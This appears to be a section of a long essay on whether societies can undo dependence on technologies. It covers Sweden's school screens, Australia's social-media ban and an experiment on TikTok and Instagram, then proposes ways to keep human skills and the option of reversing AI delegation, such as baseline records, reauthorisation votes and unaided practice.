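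Sweden's Liberals, one of the governing parties, now want schools to stop handing out personal computers. Their leader, the education minister Simona Mohamsson, said that she had grown up with computer labs and that Sweden was returning to something a little more like them, according to the Bulgarian report *Швеция с най-лошите си резултати на PISA в историята*. Test scores can show that something got worse, but not what to go back to. The minister drew on her own schooldays for that, and someone thirty years older might have wanted to close the computer labs too.

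It isn't clear that going back to books has helped. In PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, Swedish pupils scored 21 points lower in reading in 2025 than in 2022 and 18 points lower in mathematics. About 20 points correspond to a year of learning (Aliyeva, *Swedish students post worst-ever PISA results*). The government said the worse results show that its school policies are necessary (Regeringskansliet, *Försämrade Pisa-resultat visar att regeringens skolsatsningar är nödvändiga*, 2026), but it would presumably have cited better results as support for them too.

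The scores are weak evidence either way. These pupils were already about 13 when the textbook grants began. Sawchuk (2026) points out in *Reading Ability Craters on PISA International Exam* that reading scores also fell by an average of 14 points across industrialised countries, and that PISA can't establish why. Sweden is good evidence that a country can regain the wish to undo something it had made compulsory, whether or not undoing it helps.

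### Phones and social media

Some countries have similarly turned back from phones in schools. Norway banned smartphones in schools in 2024. Swedish pupils began the school year in August 2026 with phone-free days under a national rule, according to Regeringskansliet's *Mobilfri skolstart för Sveriges elever* (2026). The case for these restrictions is plausible but not conclusive. Știrile ProTV's *Testele PISA 2025 indică cele mai slabe rezultate la citire* reports that distraction by digital devices was associated with lower science scores in 59 of 82 education systems, but that the PISA report didn't recommend banning smartphones in schools.

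Australia has gone further with a law that, since 10 December 2025, has required large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent children under 16 from holding accounts. Adults, many of them parents, pushed for the law. CBS News' *Australia's under-16 social media ban faces compliance challenges* describes one campaigner, Wayne Holdsworth, whose teenage son took his own life after a criminal blackmailed him with an intimate photo. Noah Jones, a teenager, became the public face of the opposition and is a witness in a High Court challenge to the law.

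Within days, platforms had removed access to about 4.7 million accounts, according to *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*, a report by eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. That number overstates the law's effect, because one child can have several accounts and open new ones.

eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares the answers of 803 children aged 10 to 15, and of their parents, just before the law took effect and about three months after. The share of children with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. But use fell by less than half as much. Counting children who had no account of their own, 85.9% used social media before the law and 81.5% afterwards, as Khaama Press' *Kids Are Getting Around Australia’s Social Media Ban* reports. Half of those who still had accounts said that a platform hadn't yet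 asked them to confirm their age.

An independent study of 408 adolescents similarly found that more than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms after three months, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). eSafety's survey also found no change in children's wellbeing, which is unsurprising when so few had left the platforms.

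People's views of what was normal changed more than their behaviour. The share of children who thought that most people their age used social media fell from 85.1% before the law to 74.0% three months later. The share who thought that children without it were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. Fewer parents felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed. These opinions changed in about three months, whereas people took years to get used to strange weather.

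This is encouraging for anyone who wants to undo a dependence, because it suggests that even a law that works badly can shift a baseline. But the shift may not last. eSafety suspects that news coverage and talk at school explain some of it, and children's answers may go back to what they were if they notice that nearly all their friends are still online.

Children and parents also disagreed about the right age for having an account. Parents said about 15, while children said 13.6 on average, close to the minimum of 13 that most platforms had set before the law. The children seem to have taken the old rule as their standard, though each may have reached their answer independently.

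About two-thirds of parents supported the law both before it took effect and three months later. eSafety hadn't yet asked the children whether they supported it. So the only measured support for turning back came from people who remembered a childhood without social media, as pessimists would expect.

### Paying for everyone to leave

An experiment with American students suggests that people who grew up with social media may want to be rid of it too. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) asked more than 1,000 college students how much they would have to be paid to go four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. To get honest answers, they told the students that they would later draw a payment at random and offer it to those whose answers suggested they would accept it. A student who asked for more than she wanted risked losing a deal she would have liked.

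The researchers varied what everybody else would do. The table gives the average answers of students who used each platform.

| For four weeks | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| The student leaves and others carry on | Wanted $55 | Wanted $47 |
| The student leaves and the researchers ask other participants to leave too | Wanted $39 | Wanted $37 |
| All participants at the university leave, including the student | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

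Judging by the last row, TikTok's users would be $24 better off if it vanished from their campus. An economist who saw only the first row would conclude instead that TikTok made them $55 better off every four weeks. The two figures can both be right, because the $55 is what a student would need to put up with being the only one without TikTok. If using it is worth $55 more to her than being left out, and a campus without it is worth $24 more to her than using it, then leaving alone makes her $79 worse off than if nobody around her had it.

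Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people use a product because others do, although they would prefer that it didn't exist. When the researchers asked users why they stayed on a platform they wished didn't exist, 76% of Instagram users and 40% of TikTok users gave fear of missing out as their main reason.

People can therefore use a product heavily and still wish to be rid of it, so continued use doesn't prove that their preferences have adapted. The difficulty of going back, which is K in the planning town example, is high for a student who leaves alone but low if everyone leaves together. The students valued the alternative all along, but nobody was offering it to them.

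The results are less clear-cut than the averages suggest. Only 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on having it on campus, so the average depends partly on how strongly some disliked it. And while 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on having it there for four weeks, only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without it. Some may have wanted a break from TikTok, perhaps during exams, and expected to enjoy it again afterwards. College students may also differ from everyone else.

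Still, this counts against the idea that each generation accepts what it grows up with. Most of these students were small children when Instagram appeared in 2010, so few can have known life as a teenager without it, yet 57% of its users said they would prefer a world without it. They may have learned from their parents what life was like before it, or noticed how they felt after an evening on the app.

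The experiment also found a dependence that few people regret. Only 5% of students would rather live in a world without Maps, the navigation app used for comparison. Piped water is an older example, since few city households could manage without it and hardly anyone wants to go back to wells. Most of the students probably think Maps is a good exchange for knowing their way around, though a pessimist could say they have forgotten the pleasure of it. Maps also doesn't make life noticeably worse for people who don't use it, so they aren't pushed into using it because others do.

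Researchers could repeat the experiment with AI by asking programmers how much they would need to be paid to work without it for a month, first alone and then with everyone at their company doing the same. If they asked for much less in the second case, the refusals METR encountered would mostly reflect a fear of falling behind colleagues. If they asked for about the same amount, they would want AI regardless of whether their colleagues used it, though perhaps because they had grown used to it.

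### What the reversals shared

The successful campaigns had several advantages, though not every campaign had all of them. People could see who was being harmed and could measure the harm, some people still lived without the technology or remembered doing so, and a cheap substitute was available.

| Case | Visible victims | Comparison group | Measurable harm | Cheap substitute | How far it went |
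|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking indoors | Staff who never smoked | Non-smokers | Lung cancer | Smoking outside | Nearly all the way |
| Dutch streets | Children killed by cars | Cyclists, older residents | Road deaths | Bicycles | Partly |
| Navigation by GPS | Hardly any | Older officers, sailors | Little, mostly a risk | A few hours of lessons | A backup only |
| Screens in Swedish schools | Poor readers | Adults taught from books | Reading scores | Printed books | Quite far, still going |
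| Social media under 16 | Bereaved families | Parents | Disputed | Messaging, games, sport | Not far yet |

The Navy's case shows that fear of a future failure can motivate change even without victims, at least in an organisation whose job is to prepare for war. Victims and public support aren't enough when enforcement depends on companies that would lose users, as happened in Australia. The country's parliament passed tougher enforcement laws in September 2026, according to Insights' *Ten Months Logged Out?*.

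For delegation to AI, the answer depends on what people delegate. Visible victims are most likely where chatbots replace friends. 정 and 신 report in *12세 소녀 죽음 부른 SNS 막으면 끝?* that Australia's lower house has passed a bill that would make platforms protect children from AI that replaces human relationships and encourages emotional dependence. Lost skill is harder to see. A patient whose doctor misses a growth doesn't know that a doctor with more practice would have found it, and when software wrongly refuses a family's loft conversion, the family looks just like one that submitted a bad application.

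Most adults remember working without AI and can compare the two, and young adults worry about AI at least as much as their elders. Fewer people will be able to make that comparison as older workers retire. AI is also still easy to replace, since most people who let a chatbot write their letters could write one themselves. Both advantages weaken with time, unlike in the Dutch case, where anyone could still buy a bicycle and learn to ride it in a week.

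Harm from AI is measurable when it affects a testable skill. Nearly half of the pupils in the latest PISA survey regularly used AI chatbots for learning. Those who used them to write essays, summarise texts and research topics generally scored about 20 points lower in science, Știrile ProTV reports. This doesn't show that chatbots caused the difference, because weaker pupils may be keener to get help with essays. But a minister can quote the figure, as Swedish ministers quoted reading scores, while nobody has a comparable number for how well a town exercises its judgement.

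Schools are therefore the most likely place for an early reversal, and Norway has begun one. In August 2026, it almost completely banned generative AI for primary-school pupils and limited it for older ones, according to Thanh Niên. Officials could draw on teachers who remembered classrooms without generative AI, and pupils could go back to using pencils. The planning town would have none of the four advantages after twenty years, except perhaps the old files.

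In most of these reversals, the people who wanted to turn back mostly weren't the ones who depended on the technology. Non-smokers restrained smokers, admirals required lessons that midshipmen hadn't missed, and parents and ministers took screens away from children. A society can evidently correct a habit that its most habituated members like, as long as enough other people don't share it. That would be little help if nearly every adult, including legislators, depended on AI. The Dutch parents and the American students are more reassuring examples, because many of them used the thing they wanted relief from.

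### The cases missing from the list

Societies turn back from a technology only when somebody still minds what was lost, so a list of reversals leaves out the losses that everyone came to accept.

Suppose that history contains 50 technologies with harms that a fully informed person would want to undo. In 40 cases, everybody gets used to the harm and nobody campaigns against it. In the other ten, some people continue to mind, and half of their campaigns succeed. A historian who collects reversals will find five. She may conclude that the wish to turn back usually survives, because it did in all five, even though it died out in 40 of the 50 cases. Her five reversals can't reveal this, since she would find the same five if the other 40 technologies had never existed.

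The historical cases can show that people sometimes turn back from what they have grown used to, but not how often they do.

The same problem affects the list of shared advantages, since failed campaigns may have had them too. In 1972, traffic killed about 25 of every 100,000 people in the Netherlands and 26 in the United States. American officials also counted the children killed on the roads. But the United States had no comparable movement to take back the streets, and its traffic death rate is now about three times the Dutch one. Perhaps the difference was that many more Dutch people still cycled, which would fit the idea that a comparison group and a substitute matter, but two countries are too few to tell.

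To find losses that people have accepted, researchers need old records of things that nobody was worried about at the time. In 1971, Mayer Hillman and colleagues found that 80% of seven- and eight-year-olds at the English schools they surveyed travelled to school without an adult. When Hillman went back in 1990, the figure was 9%. No campaign on the Dutch scale followed. Parents may have stopped valuing the freedom children used to have, or they may have valued it as much as ever but thought the roads too dangerous. The two surveys don't show which, but without the first one, few people would have known how large the change was.

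## What could keep the earlier standard and the option of reversal alive?

A clinic or council adopting AI can deliberately start a record like Hillman's 1971 survey while its staff can still do the work without AI.

### Comparing with the first year

Suppose a clinic's doctors find adenomas in 28% of colonoscopies when they work without AI, and this rate falls by one percentage point a year. The manager wants an alarm to sound after a drop of three points. It will sound after three years if she compares each year's rate with the original 28%, but never if she compares it with the previous year's.

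| Year | Unaided detection rate | Drop since the previous year | Drop since the first record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28% | – | – |
| 1 | 27% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 26% | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 25% | 1 | 3 (alarm) |
| 4 | 24% | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 18% | 1 | 10 |

If she compares each year with the previous one, the alarm never goes off in ten years, even though the clinic's unaided detection rate falls by more than a third. Comparing with the average of the previous three years doesn't help, because each new year is only two points below that average. In both cases her baseline shifts, as it does for the residents in the baseline model.

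Comparing against a fixed reference year takes a lot of data. At a clinic with 400 unaided colonoscopies a year, the rate would appear to drop by three points or more by chance in about one comparison in six. If ten such clinics pooled their results, this would happen about once in 700 comparisons. The clinic should also average several years from before the AI arrived, since a lucky first year would make every later year look bad.

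The main drawback is that some patients must have their colonoscopy without AI. The Polish researchers could detect a decline only because the doctors worked without AI on some days. In colonoscopy, patients may lose little, since *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which this kind of AI didn't improve detection. Where AI helps a great deal, a clinic would do better to test its doctors on recorded cases.

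Few organisations have much reason to collect such figures voluntarily. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* points out that rules on human oversight typically require a person to be present without specifying how competent that person must remain. Margondai and colleagues want regulators to require organisations that use high-risk AI to report their operators' abilities both when the operators first qualify and over time.

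A record of a clinic's detection rate doesn't show why the rate changed. It may rise because the clinic bought a sharper camera, even as the doctors get worse, or fall because patients are healthier, though the doctors are as good as ever. Comparing clinics that use AI with similar ones that don't helps separate such changes from the effect of AI. If the unaided rate falls by three points in clinics with AI and by one point in those without it, AI may be responsible for about two of the three points.

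Comparison groups that work without AI are getting harder to keep, as METR found with its programmers. METR is considering assigning each developer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. This would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but METR expects it to make recruitment even more selective. An employer could instead have all its staff take turns in the comparison group, so that the group doesn't consist only of people who dislike AI, though staff who recently used AI are an imperfect substitute for people who never have.

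Figures also leave out what people used to consider good work. Before the planning officers retire, the council could ask them to decide 50 old applications and explain their reasons. Twenty years later, a recruit could decide the same 50 and compare her decisions with theirs. She might find that the officers refused to build on the corner plot because they had seen it flood, or that they were strict about dormer windows for no good reason. This exercise uses anecdotes as Pauly does, and it takes a few days of interviews. It works best if the council collects the testimony early, before anyone becomes nostalgic.

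### A few months without it

People may have to live without AI for a while, as the Dutch lived without Sunday driving in 1973, to find out whether they want the old way back. Nobody seems to have tested whether a period without AI changes what its users want.

The length of the trial matters because skills take time to return. The planning officer needs four hours for a report she once wrote in two. By the earlier model of habit, a month without AI would make her only about three minutes faster, and after a year she would still need three and a half hours. In a one-month trial, she would be comparing the software with her own out-of-practice work, and would probably be delighted to have it back. People probably relearn faster than the model predicts, but a short trial will still tend to favour whatever they are used to.

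Trials without AI are therefore much easier to hold early. When an unaided report takes two hours and an assisted one takes one, a month without AI doubles the hours needed. Once an unaided report takes four hours, the same month quadruples them, and the council must hire help or let applications pile up.

The whole office should probably take part. A single officer working by hand would fall behind her colleagues, and might dislike that more than the work itself, like the students who wanted Instagram gone but wouldn't quit on their own. The council should ask everyone what they prefer before the trial, at the end and a few months later. If their enthusiasm for working by hand disappears within weeks of getting the software back, it may also have been only habit.

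### Permission that runs out

An organisation can depend on AI for decades without ever deciding to. It buys a system for a trial, renews the licence, and stops replacing staff who leave. With a reauthorisation date, permission to use the system ends if nobody acts. The council's permission for the software to decide applications would expire after, say, three years unless councillors voted to renew it.

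A required renewal vote doesn't guarantee much thought. Britain's Parliament must pass a new Armed Forces Act every five years to keep the legal basis for military discipline, and in living memory it has always done so. A planning committee could renew its software just as routinely, especially if the officers have gone and refusing would leave nobody to do the work. The committee has a real choice only if it also has a costed plan for working without the software. Before voting, councillors could apply the reversal test to the share of cases the software now handles.

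They also need the old records. If delegation rises by four points a year and the committee meets every 18 months, it will see a rise of six points each time, which may seem too small to argue about. A review that compares the current level only with the one at the previous review has the same fault as the clinic's silent alarm.

Letting permission expire carries some risk. A council that misses a deadline shouldn't lose its software overnight, so expiry might instead start a year-long wind-down. Suppliers will also charge more for a contract that might end.

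### Sahoo's index of human influence

Sahoo proposes reviews that a measurement would trigger automatically. In *Memetic Capture*, the measurement is a Cultural Human Influence Index, which combines four numbers between 0 and 1:

index = w₁P + w₂S + w₃R + w₄D.

P is the share of people's attention that goes to culture made by humans, such as songs, stories and news. S is the share of decisions about what people get to see that humans make or meaningfully oversee, with more weight for channels that reach more people. R is the share of people's social time spent with other people instead of AI. D compares the diversity of AI-made culture with that of human culture, and can't exceed 1. The weights w add up to 1.

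The weights can change the result completely. In this invented example, the four numbers are multiplied by 100. People make a smaller share of the culture in the second year, but what AI makes becomes more varied.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Made by people (P) | 60 | 40 |
| Selected by people (S) | 50 | 50 |
| Time with people (R) | 90 | 90 |
| Diversity of AI culture (D) | 70 | 90 |
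| **Index, equal weights** | 67.5 | 67.5 |
| **Index, 40% weight on P, 20% on each of the others** | 66 | 62 |
| **Index, 40% weight on D, 20% on each of the others** | 68 | 72 |

Whether human influence has stayed the same, fallen or risen depends on what one cares about, so Sahoo wants citizens' assemblies, rather than experts, to set the weights. Members would be drawn by lot, with places guaranteed for minority cultures. The assemblies would meet in 18-month cycles and publish their decisions.

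This is fairer, but it brings back the original problem. An assembly whose members grew up with AI-made songs may see no reason to give P much weight, and the index will then improve because their standards have changed. Statisticians could guard against this by also publishing the index with its initial weights, to show how much of a change came from reweighting.

The automatic reviews avoid part of this difficulty because they depend on the four separate numbers. If any of them falls by more than a set number of points within 12 months, a regulator must investigate and the companies involved must justify what they are doing. In the example, the 20-point fall in P would presumably trigger a review whatever its weight in the index. But if the limit were three points and P fell by two points a year, it would drop from 60 to 40 in ten years without triggering a review. The trigger should therefore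 also compare each number with its value in the first year.

Sahoo does set a fixed minimum for D, but this standard can also weaken. Sahoo measures diversity by Shannon entropy, which is 4 for sixteen equally common styles, 2 for four and 1 for two. If humans produce sixteen styles and AI produces four, D is 2/4, or 0.5. If human culture shrinks to four styles and AI's to two, D is 1/2, which is still 0.5 even though most of the variety has gone. Sahoo says that the assemblies would then have to reset the minimum.

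R has a different flaw, which is that it can fall even when a person loses no human company. Somebody who spends nine hours a week with friends and one with a chatbot scores 0.9. If he adds two hours with the chatbot and still sees his friends as much as before, his score drops to 0.75. Measuring R would also require surveys and logs from people's devices, which would intrude heavily on their privacy to produce a number that is hard to interpret.

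### Flying by hand

Records and votes are of little use if nobody can still do the work. Aviation has the longest experience of keeping people in practice at tasks that machines normally do.

ACT ARC, a committee that advises the US Federal Aviation Administration on airline training, cites a NASA study which found that pilots' cognitive skills, such as navigating and recognising failures, decline quickly without practice, while their physical handling of the aircraft holds up better. By analogy, a planning officer needs practice at deciding difficult cases more than at typing reports, which she is unlikely to forget how to do.

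The FAA has encouraged manual flying since 2013. It suggested that pilots practise when their workload is low and use automation when it is high or the flying has to be precise (AVweb, *FAA Urges Maintenance Of Manual Flight Skills*). In 2017 it urged airlines to include this encouragement in their policies (Werfelman, 2017, *Maintaining Manual Skills*). The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) gives airlines more detailed recommendations for procedures and training.

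Much of this is only advice, and EASA, the European regulator, also labels its recommendations on manual flying as not mandatory. Airlines don't seem to have changed much. RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations*, a safety advisory for the Americas, reports that pilots at three large airlines flew by hand for less than five minutes per flight on average. At that rate, two pilots who split 400 short flights a year equally would each get at most about 17 hours of practice, or just over three hours if they split 80 long flights instead.

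Five minutes may be enough. According to the same advisory, new cockpit technology has helped reduce fatal accidents, so an airline that switched the automation off too often could make flying more dangerous. Airlines also don't rely only on practice during ordinary flights. Their pilots must regularly pass tests in a simulator, while most people who work with AI face no comparable test.

Researchers have suggested similar routines for AI use. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) proposes alternating assisted and unassisted work, with unassisted tasks that get gradually harder. Margondai and colleagues recommend scheduled unaided practice for clinicians. They also want military units to judge readiness by their operators' unaided performance as well as the state of their equipment. They argue that even if people can relearn a skill quickly, a pilot or a surgeon may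 need it at once.

It isn't known how much practice people need, and the more they do, the less time AI saves them. If an officer in good practice writes one report in ten by hand, she gives up only a tenth of the time the software saves her. But under the earlier model of habit, this would barely help, because her unaided time would still rise to 3.8 hours instead of 4. This estimate assumes that her skill fades in proportion to how much she uses AI. Occasional practice may well help more than that, particularly if she practises on the hardest cases, but nobody has measured its effect for this kind of work.

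### Answering before the AI does

People can also practise during their ordinary work if the software makes them think before it helps. A doctor might have to enter her own diagnosis before she sees the AI's. As Margondai and colleagues note, this would also leave a continuous record of her independent judgement, so the clinic could monitor her without withholding AI from any patient. But she might put less effort into her own diagnosis if she knows the AI's is coming.

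Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this kind of design before chatbots were common. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified this ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or first give their own answer, which they could then change.

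When the AI was wrong, people who were immediately shown its suggestion picked the right ingredient only 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people who faced one of the three obstacles and 49% for people who had no AI. The obstacles recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's wrong suggestions. They worked about equally well, so this is no reason to prefer making people answer first over the other two. Across all the questions, including those where the AI was right, the obstacles made almost no difference (57% correct with them, 56% without), presumably because they also led people to reject some good advice.

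Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that protected them best, but their evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. On a five-point scale, people rated their wish to use the system often at an average of 3.62 with the obstacles and 3.78 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The clearer result was that people who did better when the AI was wrong tended to like and trust it less. They may have disliked the effort, but catching an AI's mistakes is also a good reason to like it less.

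Later experiments support the idea that people are poor judges of which designs help them. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan for a piece of writing. Asking about the plan's hidden assumptions was the most effective way to stop people from accepting bad work, and it didn't increase their mental load. But the participants thought it was more helpful to be asked what would happen if a step changed. Asking both kinds of question may have been no better than asking neither.

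Some people prefer AI that helps them reason to AI that gives them an answer. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) compared an assistant that recommended investments with one that made people write down their own reasoning and then commented on it. The paper reports that participants split evenly between the two, and that many found ready-made recommendations disengaging and hard to check.

These designs do not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three designs meant to make participants think harder failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations.

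All of these experiments measured mistakes people made with the AI present, but the worry here is what people can do without it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) comes closer to measuring that. In its logic puzzles, people used AI more when asking for help cost less, and those who asked did worse after the researchers took the AI away. The paper suggests letting people attempt a puzzle before they get help, but the researchers didn't test this.

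A gentler approach is to tell people how they have been using AI and leave the decision to them. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Designing Against Deskilling* with 704 people. Most practised fractions with an AI assistant that gave complete answers only on request, and some of these saw notes between exercises about how much help they had requested and what this meant for their skills. Those who saw the notes asked for fewer complete answers. On a later test without AI, they did better than assistant users who hadn't seen the notes, and about as well as people who had practised without AI.

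The notes seem to have worked by interrupting a habit. After requesting one complete answer, people requested the next one too 70% of the time without the notes and 56% of the time with them. The researchers also offered some participants more points for using less help. These people used the assistant less, but they didn't clearly ask for fewer complete answers or do better on the test.

The result is promising but fragile. The plausible range for the improvement in test scores just includes zero. It is also unclear whether the assistant had harmed performance, since people who used it without notes or rewards solved 62% of the test problems, compared with 65% for people who never had it. The experiment lasted only one session. Margondai and colleagues say nobody has yet shown that any measure prevents the slow loss of ability over years.

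### Whose values do the measures protect?

A resident who likes the planning software may find all this insulting. She didn't ask anyone to stay in practice on her behalf, and the council is spending her taxes to protect an earlier generation's idea of good government. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) offer her some support in *AI as Part of Self*. They think that losing a skill isn't necessarily bad in itself, and that the danger lies in delegating to AI without clear limits and roles.

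Her objection has much more force against measures that make the choice for her than against those that inform it.

| Measure | Step it protects | Main cost | What it does to the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record against a first year | Judging | Some work without AI | Informs it |
| Comparison group | Judging | Some people go without AI | Informs it, but restricts the group |
| Testimony | Judging | Interviews | Informs it |
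| Months without AI | Wanting | Slow work | Makes it for a while, to inform it |
| Reauthorisation | Wanting | Meetings, dearer contracts | Requires one, either way |
| Sahoo's index and reviews | Judging and wanting | Data collection, privacy | Informs it |
| Sahoo's diversity minimum | Wanting | Less freedom for producers | Makes it |
| Unaided practice | Being able | Staff time | Keeps it open |
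| Answering first | Being able | Effort, some irritation | Makes a small one every time |
| Notes about one's own use | Being able | Very little | Informs it |

A clinic can record its detection rate without telling patients what to want. The 28% gives them a comparison, and a patient who learns that the doctors now find 18% without AI may reasonably reply that the doctors always have AI. But the choice of what to record can still slant the information. A council that keeps figures only on what its officers did well is campaigning for them, so it should also record how long they took and how often two of them disagreed about the same loft.

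Requiring people to keep up a skill is easy to defend when it protects others. Airlines test pilots' manual flying for the sake of the passengers, whatever the pilots think of it, and the same reasoning applies to a doctor who may have to work through a power cut. It doesn't extend to a driver who can't cross her city without satellite navigation, so nobody should make her practise with a map, but her phone could offer to tell her how long it has been since she last found her way without it.

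The planning office is a harder case, because keeping its officers in practice protects an option that residents may never use. Some spending is still justified, because letting the officers go is harder to reverse than keeping them. If the town keeps them needlessly, it wastes some money every year but can stop at any time, whereas if it lets the last of them go and regrets it, it needs years to train new ones and may have nobody left to train them. The same argument could be made for keeping blacksmiths, though, so it doesn't justify unlimited spending.

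The residents should therefore be able to end the practice too. A council could require two votes a few years apart, with the old records available to voters and a trial in between. If both votes went against keeping the officers in practice and the council did so anyway, it would be overruling the residents' choice instead of protecting it.
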